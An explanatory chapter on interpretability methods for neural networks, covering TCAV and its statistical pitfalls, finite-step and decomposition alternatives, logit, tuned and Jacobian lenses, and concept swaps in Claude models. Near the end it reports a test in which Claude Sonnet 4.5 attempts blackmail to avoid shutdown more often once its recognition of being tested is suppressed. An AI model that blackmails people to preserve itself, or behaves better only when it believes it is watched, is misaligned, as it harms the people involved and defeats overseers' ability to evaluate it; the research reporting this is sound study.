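TCAV splits the network at one layer. The part before the split turns a picture x into an activation vector a, and the part after it turns a into one logit per class. Let h(a) be the logit for "zebra".

1. Compute a CAV for "striped" at this layer and scale it to length 1. Call it v.
2. Run a picture of a zebra through the network to get a.
3. Compute the gradient ∇h(a). It has one number per neuron, the rate at which the logit changes when that neuron's activation rises slightly.
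4. Take the dot product S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.
5. Repeat this for all the zebra pictures. The TCAV score is the share of them with S(x) above zero.

S(x) is a directional derivative. Moving the activation a small distance ε along v changes the logit by about εS(x), so if S(x) is 3, a step of 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. A TCAV score of 1 means a small step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" logit for every zebra picture. A score of 0 means it does so for none of them, and a score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent sign.

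The choice of concept vector can reverse the sign of the sensitivity. In the earlier two-neuron example of filters and patterns, the mean difference had the direction (1, 0) and the classifier direction was (1, −1)/√2. If the gradient is (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 along the mean difference and (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.71 along the classifier direction. If all the pictures had this gradient, the TCAV score would be 1 with the mean difference and 0 with the classifier direction, which is the kind of vector Kim and colleagues used. The mean difference gives the correct sign in this example, since the concept raises only the first neuron and so raises the logit.

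Counting signs also ignores the size of each effect. Suppose five pictures have derivatives of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, −3 and −2. Three are positive, so the score is 0.6, which looks like mild support for the class, but the average derivative is −4.96 / 5 ≈ −1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept-based explanations, describes a "magnitude" version of TCAV that reports this average. Because one extreme derivative can dominate the average, looking at all the derivatives is safer.

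### Testing a score against chance

A CAV trained on randomly chosen pictures also yields a score. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, with the same concept pictures but a new batch of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of vectors trained on random pictures alone. This is the better comparison, because the scores of random vectors don't have to average 0.5. In layers close to the output, the gradient may be almost the same for every picture of a class, and then nearly any vector scores close to 0 or 1.

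The t-test is also easy to pass with enough runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.2/√500 ≈ 0.009. An average score of 0.53 would count as significant, although it indicates almost no consistent effect. Every run also uses the same concept pictures, so adding runs doesn't help detect badly chosen ones.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, checked TCAV's t-test on pairs of a concept and a class that seemed unrelated: texture for "great white shark" and colour for "apron". The result was significant in every layer they tried. They replaced the t-test with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels of the concept examples, trains a vector on the shuffled labels and computes its score. The p-value is the share of shuffled vectors with a score at least as extreme as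 the real vector's.

For sharks, this change alone lowered TCAV's false positives from 100 to 60 per cent. Combining it with a different sensitivity measure, which moves the activation a finite distance, lowered them to 13 per cent, and to zero after a correction for multiple tests. Nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, so some of the results counted as false positives may be correct.

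### Zebras, captions and eye scans

Kim and colleagues tried TCAV on two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. In one layer, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but its vectors failed the significance test. "Arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested, and earlier visualisations of the class had shown arms holding the weights. The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron". These results are plausible, but no one had an independent measure of what the networks relied on.

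A controlled experiment came closer to providing one. The researchers built a dataset of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a caption written in each picture. They trained four networks on versions in which different proportions of the captions were wrong, so each network could learn to rely on the caption, the rest of the picture or both. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out which it had learned to use.

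Accuracy on cabs without captions stayed high for all four networks, and TCAV scored the picture concept above the caption concept in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the score for the picture concept both rose as the training captions became less reliable. High accuracy without captions shows that a network can classify the images without them, but not that captions have no effect on its output when they are present.

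The same networks were used for a comparison with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a class score. Fifty people looked at these maps and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered to the network. They identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

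The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For level 1, a kind of aneurysm that indicates a higher level also scored relatively high. This was consistent with a known error, since the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. The TCAV scores led to a useful hypothesis about the error, but the researchers didn't test it by changing the network.

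### Layers, overlapping concepts and positions

Nicolson and colleagues identified three properties of concept vectors that can make TCAV scores misleading. They studied these properties partly on Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes in which the researcher controls how concepts and classes relate.

The first property is that vectors for one concept at different layers are not equivalent, for the reason given earlier with the rectifier. One experiment measured this mismatch in ResNet-50, an image classifier. It added the vector for "striped" at one layer, ran the network forward to a later layer, and compared the result with adding the later layer's own "striped" vector there. The mismatch was smaller than for random vectors but stayed above zero, even when the later vector was optimised to reduce it.

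TCAV scores for the same concept and class can contradict each other at different layers, and a researcher who tests only one layer cannot see this. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the vectors detected crosses with over 93 per cent accuracy at both. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but no effect at earlier ones. On average, over 90 per cent of layers agreed on the direction of an effect, but for 23 per cent of the concept and class pairs in Elements, and 14 per cent of those in ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

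Vectors can also be entangled, meaning that a vector for one concept partly encodes another. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on pictures where colour and shape were independent and another on pictures where only triangles were red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar in the second network than in the first. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, and in the first network only "striped" and "triangle" scored high for it across several layers. In the second, "red" also scored high.

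Nicolson and colleagues argue that this score is misleading, because the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. That shows the network doesn't need red to classify them correctly, but it could still use red as extra evidence, which would never cause a mistake if everything red is a triangle. Testing it on striped red squares would be a better way to check whether it uses red. One can't tell from the TCAV score alone whether the network uses red or the vector for "red" points partly towards triangles. The recommended precaution is to compute the cosine similarities between related concept vectors and compare them with what one would expect.

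If a concept vector has a separate set of numbers for each place in the picture, it can depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures. Nicolson and colleagues measured the length of the vector at each place. When the stripes could be anywhere in the example pictures, the lengths were about equal on average. When the stripes were only on the left, the lengths were close to zero on the right, so the right half of the picture contributed almost nothing to the TCAV score. Plotting these lengths can reveal an accidental bias in where the concept appears in the examples.

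Nicolson and colleagues also made such one-sided vectors on purpose. For a network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes or triangles on the left scored high, while vectors for stripes or triangles on the right often scored no differently from random vectors.

The researchers then applied their advice to a melanoma classifier, with 70 pictures per concept. When they used random pictures as negative examples, the vectors for medical concepts detected those concepts with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when they instead used pictures in which a specialist had marked the concept as absent. Vectors for possible distractions, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90 per cent. If a vector barely beats guessing, its TCAV score means little even when it is statistically significant, so the detection accuracy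 should appear beside the score.

### Scores that change from run to run

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how the vector varies when only the random pictures change. They proved, under mild assumptions, that its variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many examples cuts the variance to about a tenth. Experiments on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text supported this result. The variance of S(x) for each picture falls at the same rate.

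The TCAV score often doesn't stabilise in this way. In many of the experiments, its variance fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline pictures, whose true sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose a picture's sensitivity is exactly zero, and the estimate of it has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 random examples and 0.01 with 10,000. The second estimate is ten times more precise, but it is still positive half the time, so whether the picture counts towards the score is still random. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using many examples and the mean difference to get a stable vector, but averaging several runs with fewer examples each to get a stable TCAV score.

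In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) object to dividing the examples between runs, because this makes each run's vector noisier and moves the average score towards 0.5. For example, if the true sensitivity is 0.1 and the estimate from all the examples has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is positive 84 per cent of the time. Splitting the examples into five batches raises the standard deviation to 0.22, and the estimate is then positive only 67 per cent of the time.

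They propose computing one vector from all the examples and replacing each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S(x) / τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of S(x) caused by the choice of examples, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. If S(x) is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the vote is Φ(0.5) = 0.69 instead of 1. If S(x) is −0.1, it is 0.31 instead of 0. With normally distributed noise and no prior expectation about the sensitivity, each vote equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A flatter version of the function has the same average as the multi-run score and, under their assumptions, no larger variance.

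This works well against noise, and it avoids training hundreds of vectors. Schnoor and colleagues also say it takes the size of the sensitivity into account, but the formula above does so only relative to the noise. If τ is 0.001 in the example with five pictures, the derivatives of 0.01 and 0.02 count as almost exactly 1, those of −3 and −2 count as 0, and the score is 0.6 again.

### Moving the activation a finite distance

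A derivative describes the effect of an extremely small step. Suppose the later layers compute a logit as max(0, p − 3), where p is the dot product of the activation with the concept vector. At p = 2 the derivative is zero, so the logit seems not to depend on the concept. But adding enough of the concept vector to the activation to raise p to 4 raises the logit to 1.

Pfau and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the vector to the activation, rerun the rest of the network and record how much the class probability P changes:

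s(x) = P(a + αv) − P(a)

This method, called RCAV, uses the same operation as steering, but to measure the output's sensitivity to a concept. The main experiments used a step size α of 10.

The researchers compared the results with the effect of changing the concept in the pictures themselves. In one dataset, they gave items of clothing different textures and could gradually blend one texture into another. In the other, a set of microscope pictures of lymph nodes, they raised the contrast of cancerous tissue during training so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast by 3 per cent and recorded how much each prediction moved. A good sensitivity measure should rank the pictures in the same order as the changes in prediction do.

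RCAV put pairs of lymph-node pictures in the right order 92 per cent of the time and TCAV 45 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Those results come from an early layer where TCAV did especially badly. At three later layers, TCAV got 68 to 70 per cent of pairs right and RCAV 83 to 91 per cent. For clothing, RCAV was right 64 per cent of the time and TCAV 53 per cent.

Pfau and colleagues attribute TCAV's failure to its reliance on a linear approximation, but another of their results suggests that this is only part of the reason. With a step of 0.1 instead of 10, RCAV still ordered 81 per cent of the lymph-node pairs correctly at that early layer. The average change in probability shrank by the same factor of 100, as it would if the network's response were linear. Much of RCAV's advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps from measuring the probability of a class,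 which also depends on the logits of the other classes.

A large finite step can produce activations that no real picture would. A finite step of any size also can't correct a bad vector. If the vector for "red" points partly towards "triangle", moving further along it strengthens both concepts.

### Sensitivity is not yet use

A gradient provides causal evidence because it gives the effect of a tiny change to the activation in the actual network. A reliably positive S(x) shows that later layers respond to the direction. How much the concept affects real predictions also depends on how much activations vary along that direction. If the sensitivity is 5 but the activations of real pictures differ by only 0.01 along the vector, the concept moves the logit by about 0.05. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and differences of 4, it moves the logit by about 2.

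Finding out whether the network relies on stripes still requires removing them from the pictures or the activations, as in the earlier ablation tests. Editing the pictures also tests whether changing the concept moves the activation along the vector, which neither TCAV nor RCAV checks.

Correlations in the test pictures can make a concept seem important even when the network could not have learned it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without one artifact, the outline of a microscope lens. They then added the outline to test pictures, mostly of melanomas, and measured its apparent importance relative to eight other artifacts and nine diagnoses. If all 18 concepts were equally important, each would have a share of 5.6 per cent. As the correlation between the outline and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the outline's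 share, measured with a linear probe, grew to as much as 12 per cent. Scores based on CAVs were also too high.

In a similar test with a timestamp, the score based on classifier CAVs varied between 0.5 and 11 per cent across sets of test pictures. The score based on mean differences was steadier but stayed at about 9 per cent. This fits the earlier example of stripes and animals, where the mean difference also included a concept that occurred together with the intended one.

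Rane and colleagues' own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. Using ICON, they estimated that each of the two artifacts explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the last two layers. They also tested ICON on simulated pictures, where they could change one concept at a time and measure its true share of the variation. At the layer before the logits, ICON's error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives.

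ICON can correct only for labelled concepts, although it does report how much variation they leave unexplained. The skin-cancer test also assumes that a network can't depend on something absent from its training data. A network may still react to an unfamiliar object by accident, and comparing its output for the same picture with and without the lens would check this directly.

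## How a concept vector reaches the output words

TCAV measures how a concept vector affects the score of one class. A language model has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so researchers can measure which words a vector makes more or less likely. A vector in a middle layer may have dozens of layers after it. The residual stream carries the vector forward unchanged, so part of its effect on the logits is direct. The rest depends on how the vector changes the outputs of later layers.

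### Multiplying by the unembedding matrix

Suppose the vector for "sad" is (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the unembedding matrix's rows for "grief" and "party" are (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0). If we add the vector to the stream and the later layers' outputs stay the same, the direct effect is to change the logit for "grief" by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the logit for "party" by −0.5. Under softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits. This difference grows by 1.5, so the odds of "grief" over "party" rise by a factor of e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, regardless of the other tokens in the vocabulary.

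Real models also normalise the final stream before this multiplication. If the normalisation divides every entry by 5, the changes shrink to 0.2 and −0.1, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.35. The size of the effect therefore depends on both the concept vector and the length of the whole stream.

The logit lens, named in a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer. If the vector is an activation, the result is a ranking of tokens, as if the model had stopped at that layer. Researchers also apply the logit lens to concept vectors to see which words they directly promote. They use the results to name sparse-autoencoder features and to check steering vectors, including those for emotions.

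The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as it does at the end. This is reasonable in late layers but often fails in early ones, where later layers still have to convert the information into another form. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the logit lens useful but often brittle. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, a linear map plus a constant, trained to predict the model's final output from that layer's activations. It predicted the output more reliably than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. But predicting the final output well doesn't necessarily show what the layer represents.

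### Feed-forward layers as stored vectors

Feed-forward layers are one reason why the direct effect is incomplete. Each neuron adds its fixed weight vector, often called a value vector, to the stream in proportion to its activation. If the activations are g₁, g₂, … and the value vectors are w₁, w₂, …, the layer's output is

g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + …

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva and colleagues (2022) multiplied value vectors by the unembedding matrix and found that many promote a group of related words, such as food and drink. They also strengthened a few hand-picked value vectors, which cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half.

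A concept vector can activate such neurons and so change the output indirectly, an effect the logit lens does not measure. In the example with "grief", suppose a later neuron's input is the dot product of the stream with (1, 0, 1), and its value vector is (0, −1, 0). Adding the vector for "sad" raises the neuron's input by 1. If the neuron is already active, it adds another (0, −1, 0) to the stream, which lowers the logit for "party" by a further 1 and does not change the logit for "grief". The odds of "grief" over "party" now rise by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12.

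In 2024, Hong and others used value vectors to test methods meant to make a language model forget a topic. Each value vector in their benchmark, ConceptVectors, comes from one of two open models and promotes words about one specific concept. The usual methods stopped the models from talking about the concept but barely changed its value vector. Directly damaging the vector removed more of the knowledge and made it harder to recover with manipulative prompts.

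### Averaging over contexts

The neuron in the example affects "party" only when it is active, so the vector's total effect depends on the context. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which handles this by averaging the effect over many contexts.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in an earlier stream rises slightly. TCAV uses the same kind of derivative, but for a single score. For layer ℓ, the researchers compute

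J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final stream at the same token or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this table and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, a direction in layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

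Suppose the neuron in the running example is active in half of all contexts. The vector for "sad" then lowers the logit for "party" by 0.5 in half of the contexts and by 1.5 in the other half, so its average effect is −1. The J-lens vector for "party" is (−1.5, 1, −0.5). Its dot product with the "sad" vector, (0.5, 0, 0.5), is also −1, whereas the logit lens gives −0.5.

A Jacobian computed on a single prompt describes that prompt much more accurately than an average over many prompts does. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) changed how gradients are computed so that the Jacobian for one input reproduces the model's prediction almost exactly. This worked for several families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. But the Jacobian changes with every input, and it mixes what a direction generally means with how the model uses it in that prompt.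 Strengthening "France" should make "Paris" more likely if the prompt asks for a capital and "Europe" more likely if it asks for a continent. Averaging over many contexts weakens both effects and leaves the general tendency to mention France.

Including later tokens in the average also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", its feed-forward layers retrieve many facts about him, including his link to basketball, before anything in the text shows they will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but quite likely to appear later. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the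 current token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

### Three bands of layers

The words that rank highest in the J-lens change with depth in a fairly regular way. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbered its layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of its depth. They divide the model into three bands:

- **Up to about layer 38:** the readings are noisy and mostly meaningless.
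- **About layers 38 to 92:** the top words often name ideas that appear in neither the prompt nor the next token, and the same word can stay near the top over many tokens.
- **After about layer 92:** the top words are mostly predictions of the next token.

In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "arithmetic" highly in the earlier layers of the middle band, then "nine", and then "seven". In the last layers, the top-ranked token was "edly", which the model needed to finish the word.

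Evidence for the boundary at layer 38 also comes from an experiment that doesn't rely on the lens. The researchers blended the embeddings of two country names, fed the result to the model, and measured which country the activation was closer to. As they changed the mixture, the activation moved gradually between the countries in early layers but switched sharply from about layer 38 onward. This suggests that the model's processing changes there, but the early layers could still hold concepts in a form that the lens can't read.

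The J-lens finds the intermediate concepts a model works out more reliably than the older logit lens and tuned lens. For example, one question had the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed fragments of words below layer 58, and "Mars" and "red" only after that. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens did best on all six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but that isn't a weakness here because a lens that goes straight to the answer doesn't show the intermediate steps.

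Nanda suggests that the tuned lens behaves this way because it is trained to predict what tends to follow from an activation, including results that later layers have not yet computed. On this account, a derivative measures only the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger much further processing.

### Swapping one concept for another

Seeing "Mars" in a lens is evidence that the model detected the concept. To test whether a model uses a concept it has detected, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in the activations. They found the amounts of the two concepts' J-lens vectors that best fit the activation, then swapped those amounts and left the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would have 1 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" after the swap.

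With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the vector for "fight" with the one for "light" also changed the planned ending of a rhyming couplet from "coming fight" to "morning light", including the word before the rhyme.

These are selected examples, so the success rates are more informative. For 50 questions with one unstated step, replacing the intermediate concept made the answer that fits the new concept the model's top prediction in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the first swap does not edit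 the answer directly. If it did, for example because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

The same vector can also feed several different calculations. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent accordingly. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when its strength was doubled. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The swap failed especially often for number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or it represents them along directions that differ from their J-lens vectors.

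### Words in the lens that the model doesn't use

A concept can appear in the lens without affecting the model's task. The researchers had Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the concept of each passage's language for another inside the model. With Spanish swapped for French, the model said a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all three tasks. The pattern was the same across eight passages.

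Conversely, the model can use information that the lens doesn't show. To break lines at the right width, a model must track how many characters it has written. When Sonnet 4.5 broke lines correctly, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

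The model can carry the same information in two forms, and which form affects the output depends on the task. If ablating a J-lens vector for "Spanish" doesn't change how fluently the model writes Spanish, the model may still be using the language's identity in the other form.

### A small share of the activation

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few at a time, usually at most 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of activations these combinations can produce the J-space. At any layer, the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

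The J-space also accounts for little of an ordinary concept vector. The researchers computed each vector by taking the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The part inside the J-space made up a median of 6 to 7 per cent of each vector's squared length, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole vector. They then tested whether that small part could change which item the model named when asked to think of, say, a sport. A second experiment used vectors for the intermediate concepts in 90 two-step questions, where the J-space part made up roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the squared length.

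| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | New two-step answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for single words | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-lens amounts held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

In the naming experiment, all the changes were scaled to the same size, so the J-space part's greater effect wasn't due to its size. The last row suggests that even the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. J-lens vectors should have some advantage in these tests, because the method selects directions by their effect on output words. This advantage explains the naming result better than the result on the two-step questions, where the model never outputs the swapped concept. In practice,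 most of a mean-difference vector's length may have little to do with its effect on what the model writes.

Later layers seem to respond unusually strongly to these directions. In the middle band, the next feed-forward layer amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Attention layers also matter. Each has several heads, which copy different information between tokens. The researchers switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the middle band that were best at copying J-lens vectors. At the worst-affected layers, only 67 per cent of the top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent after switching off random heads from the same layers. The model's first choice of next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads.

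### Removing the strongest directions

A broader experiment removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. The researchers kept the directions for words the model was about to output, in order to target intermediate steps. Removing directions over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Scores for classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a text barely changed. Performance on translation, summarisation and sonnet writing fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold in its activations.

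A concept vector can also affect later parts of an answer through the words the model has already written, which complicates any experiment that lets the model write at length. In a test scenario where an email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 then said the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs instead of 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Nanda suggests that part of this change may occur because removing the vectors just stops the model from writing such words, and their absence then affects what it writes next.

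### What the lens misses

Each J-lens vector represents a single token, so the lens shows only part of a word that takes several tokens. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". For such words, Gurnee and colleagues tried a second method, the template lens. They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a word, then computed essentially the Fisher discriminant between the activations just before that word and those just before other words. They used the resulting vectors to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven", which changed the model's answer about the composer's nationality from Russian to German. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer.

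A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about how many legs a spider has or to a story about eight spiders. Some readings in the middle layers make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know why.

It is also unclear how many separate ideas the J-space can hold. The estimate of about 25 active vectors probably counts some ideas several times, as the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache argue in the invited commentaries. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the lens's top 25 included only about six of them at any point across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer.

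Nanda and two students reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using just 25 texts to compute the average. The replication is valuable because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which made that detail less clear in Qwen. Nanda considers the J-lens good for generating hypotheses but weaker for confirming them, and he expects false positives. He also warns that errors in the vectors do more harm in interventions than in reading, because removing an inaccurate vector leaves part of the concept behind and disturbs other things.

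Other people have made the method easier to test. *JLence*, an independent implementation for Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, runs on a laptop. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced readings for 12 open models on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals. Researchers don't yet know how the J-space depends on a model's size or when it forms during training. Anthropic compares the J-space with a theory of conscious access in the brain, but says in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) that the results don't show whether Claude is conscious or feels anything.

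### From Dallas to Austin

The J-lens shows which concepts are present at each layer but not which earlier concepts produced them. An attribution graph shows those connections for a single prompt. Its nodes are features of the kind sparse autoencoders find, and its arrows show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output.

Lindsey and others (2025) used these graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a graph as follows.

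1. Train a substitute for the feed-forward layers that computes approximately the same outputs using a large set of sparse features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, whereas this substitute predicts what the layers will add to the stream.
2. Run the prompt, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at the values they take on it. The contribution of each feature to the input of the next is then linear.
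3. Add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong, so that the total matches the real model on this prompt.
4. Calculate each arrow as the strength of the earlier feature times its effect per unit on the later one.
5. Remove the weak arrows and group features with similar meanings.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, while the words "capital" and "state" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Both groups helped activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

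Two concepts can combine to select a word. Suppose the Texas feature has strength 2 and adds 0.4 per unit to the Austin feature's input, while the capital feature has strength 3 and adds 0.5 per unit. Their contributions are 0.8 and 1.5. If the Austin feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 2, neither contribution is enough alone, but their total of 2.3 is. The logit lens can't show this route, because the vector for "Texas" promotes "Austin" only when the capital feature is also active.

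The graph describes a substitute model, so the researchers checked it against the original. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland. The original model's answer changed to "Sacramento", the capital of California, which is good evidence for the intermediate step. The J-lens swaps suggest the same kind of processing and don't rely on a trained substitute.

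Attribution graphs often don't produce such a clear account. Lindsey and others reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. One reason is that the method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the token the information came from.

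### From an emotion to neurons and attention heads

Researchers can also start from a concept vector and look for the parts of the model that write it into the stream. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for the expression of anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust, mainly in LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers.

They used 480 short descriptions of everyday events without emotion words, and told the model to reply to each description in each of the six emotions. For each event and emotion, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt and subtracted that event's average over all six emotions. They then averaged the results over all events to get one vector per emotion at each layer, and scaled each vector to length 1.

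Finding the neurons behind such a vector takes only a dot product. If v is the vector for anger and neuron j has activation gⱼ and value vector wⱼ, the neuron moves the stream along v by

gⱼ(wⱼ · v)

A neuron with an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.3 contributes 1.2. A more active neuron, with an activation of 10 but a dot product of 0.05, contributes only 0.5. For attention, the researchers switched off one head at a time and measured how much the stream's projection on v fell.

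The researchers then removed the highest-ranked neurons in every layer and measured the projection on new events. It fell sharply when they removed two to four neurons per layer, and removing as many as 128 changed it little further. Removing the highest-ranked heads gave a similar result, while removing random neurons or heads had almost no effect. But the researchers had ranked the neurons by how much they add to the projection, so removing the top ones was bound to lower it. The experiment shows that a few neurons in each layer contribute much of the projection, but it didn't measure whether the model's replies became less angry.

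Their final experiment did look at the replies. For each emotion, the researchers chose about 560 neurons and attention heads across the model, with more in the layers that most affected the final stream. They removed the instruction to express an emotion and instead shifted each chosen neuron and head by the average change that the instruction had caused in it. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the style of the reply matched the emotion.

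| Method | Replies that matched the emotion |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96% |
| Adding the emotion vector to the stream in layers 11 to 20 | 91.22% |
| Changing the chosen neurons and heads | 99.65% |

Out of 2,880 replies per method, about 30 failed in the first row and about 10 in the last. The gain over adding a vector is larger and comes mostly from surprise, which rose from 68 to 100 per cent. However, the two interventions also differ in how many layers they change and how strongly, so the result doesn't show that targeting particular neurons and heads caused the gain. Making the same kind of change to 560 random parts and judging the replies would be a useful comparison.

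The neurons chosen for different emotions overlapped by about 6 per cent on average, while the attention heads overlapped by 45 per cent. This would be consistent with shared heads bringing information about the required emotion to the last token, and separate neurons then adding the vector for each emotion.

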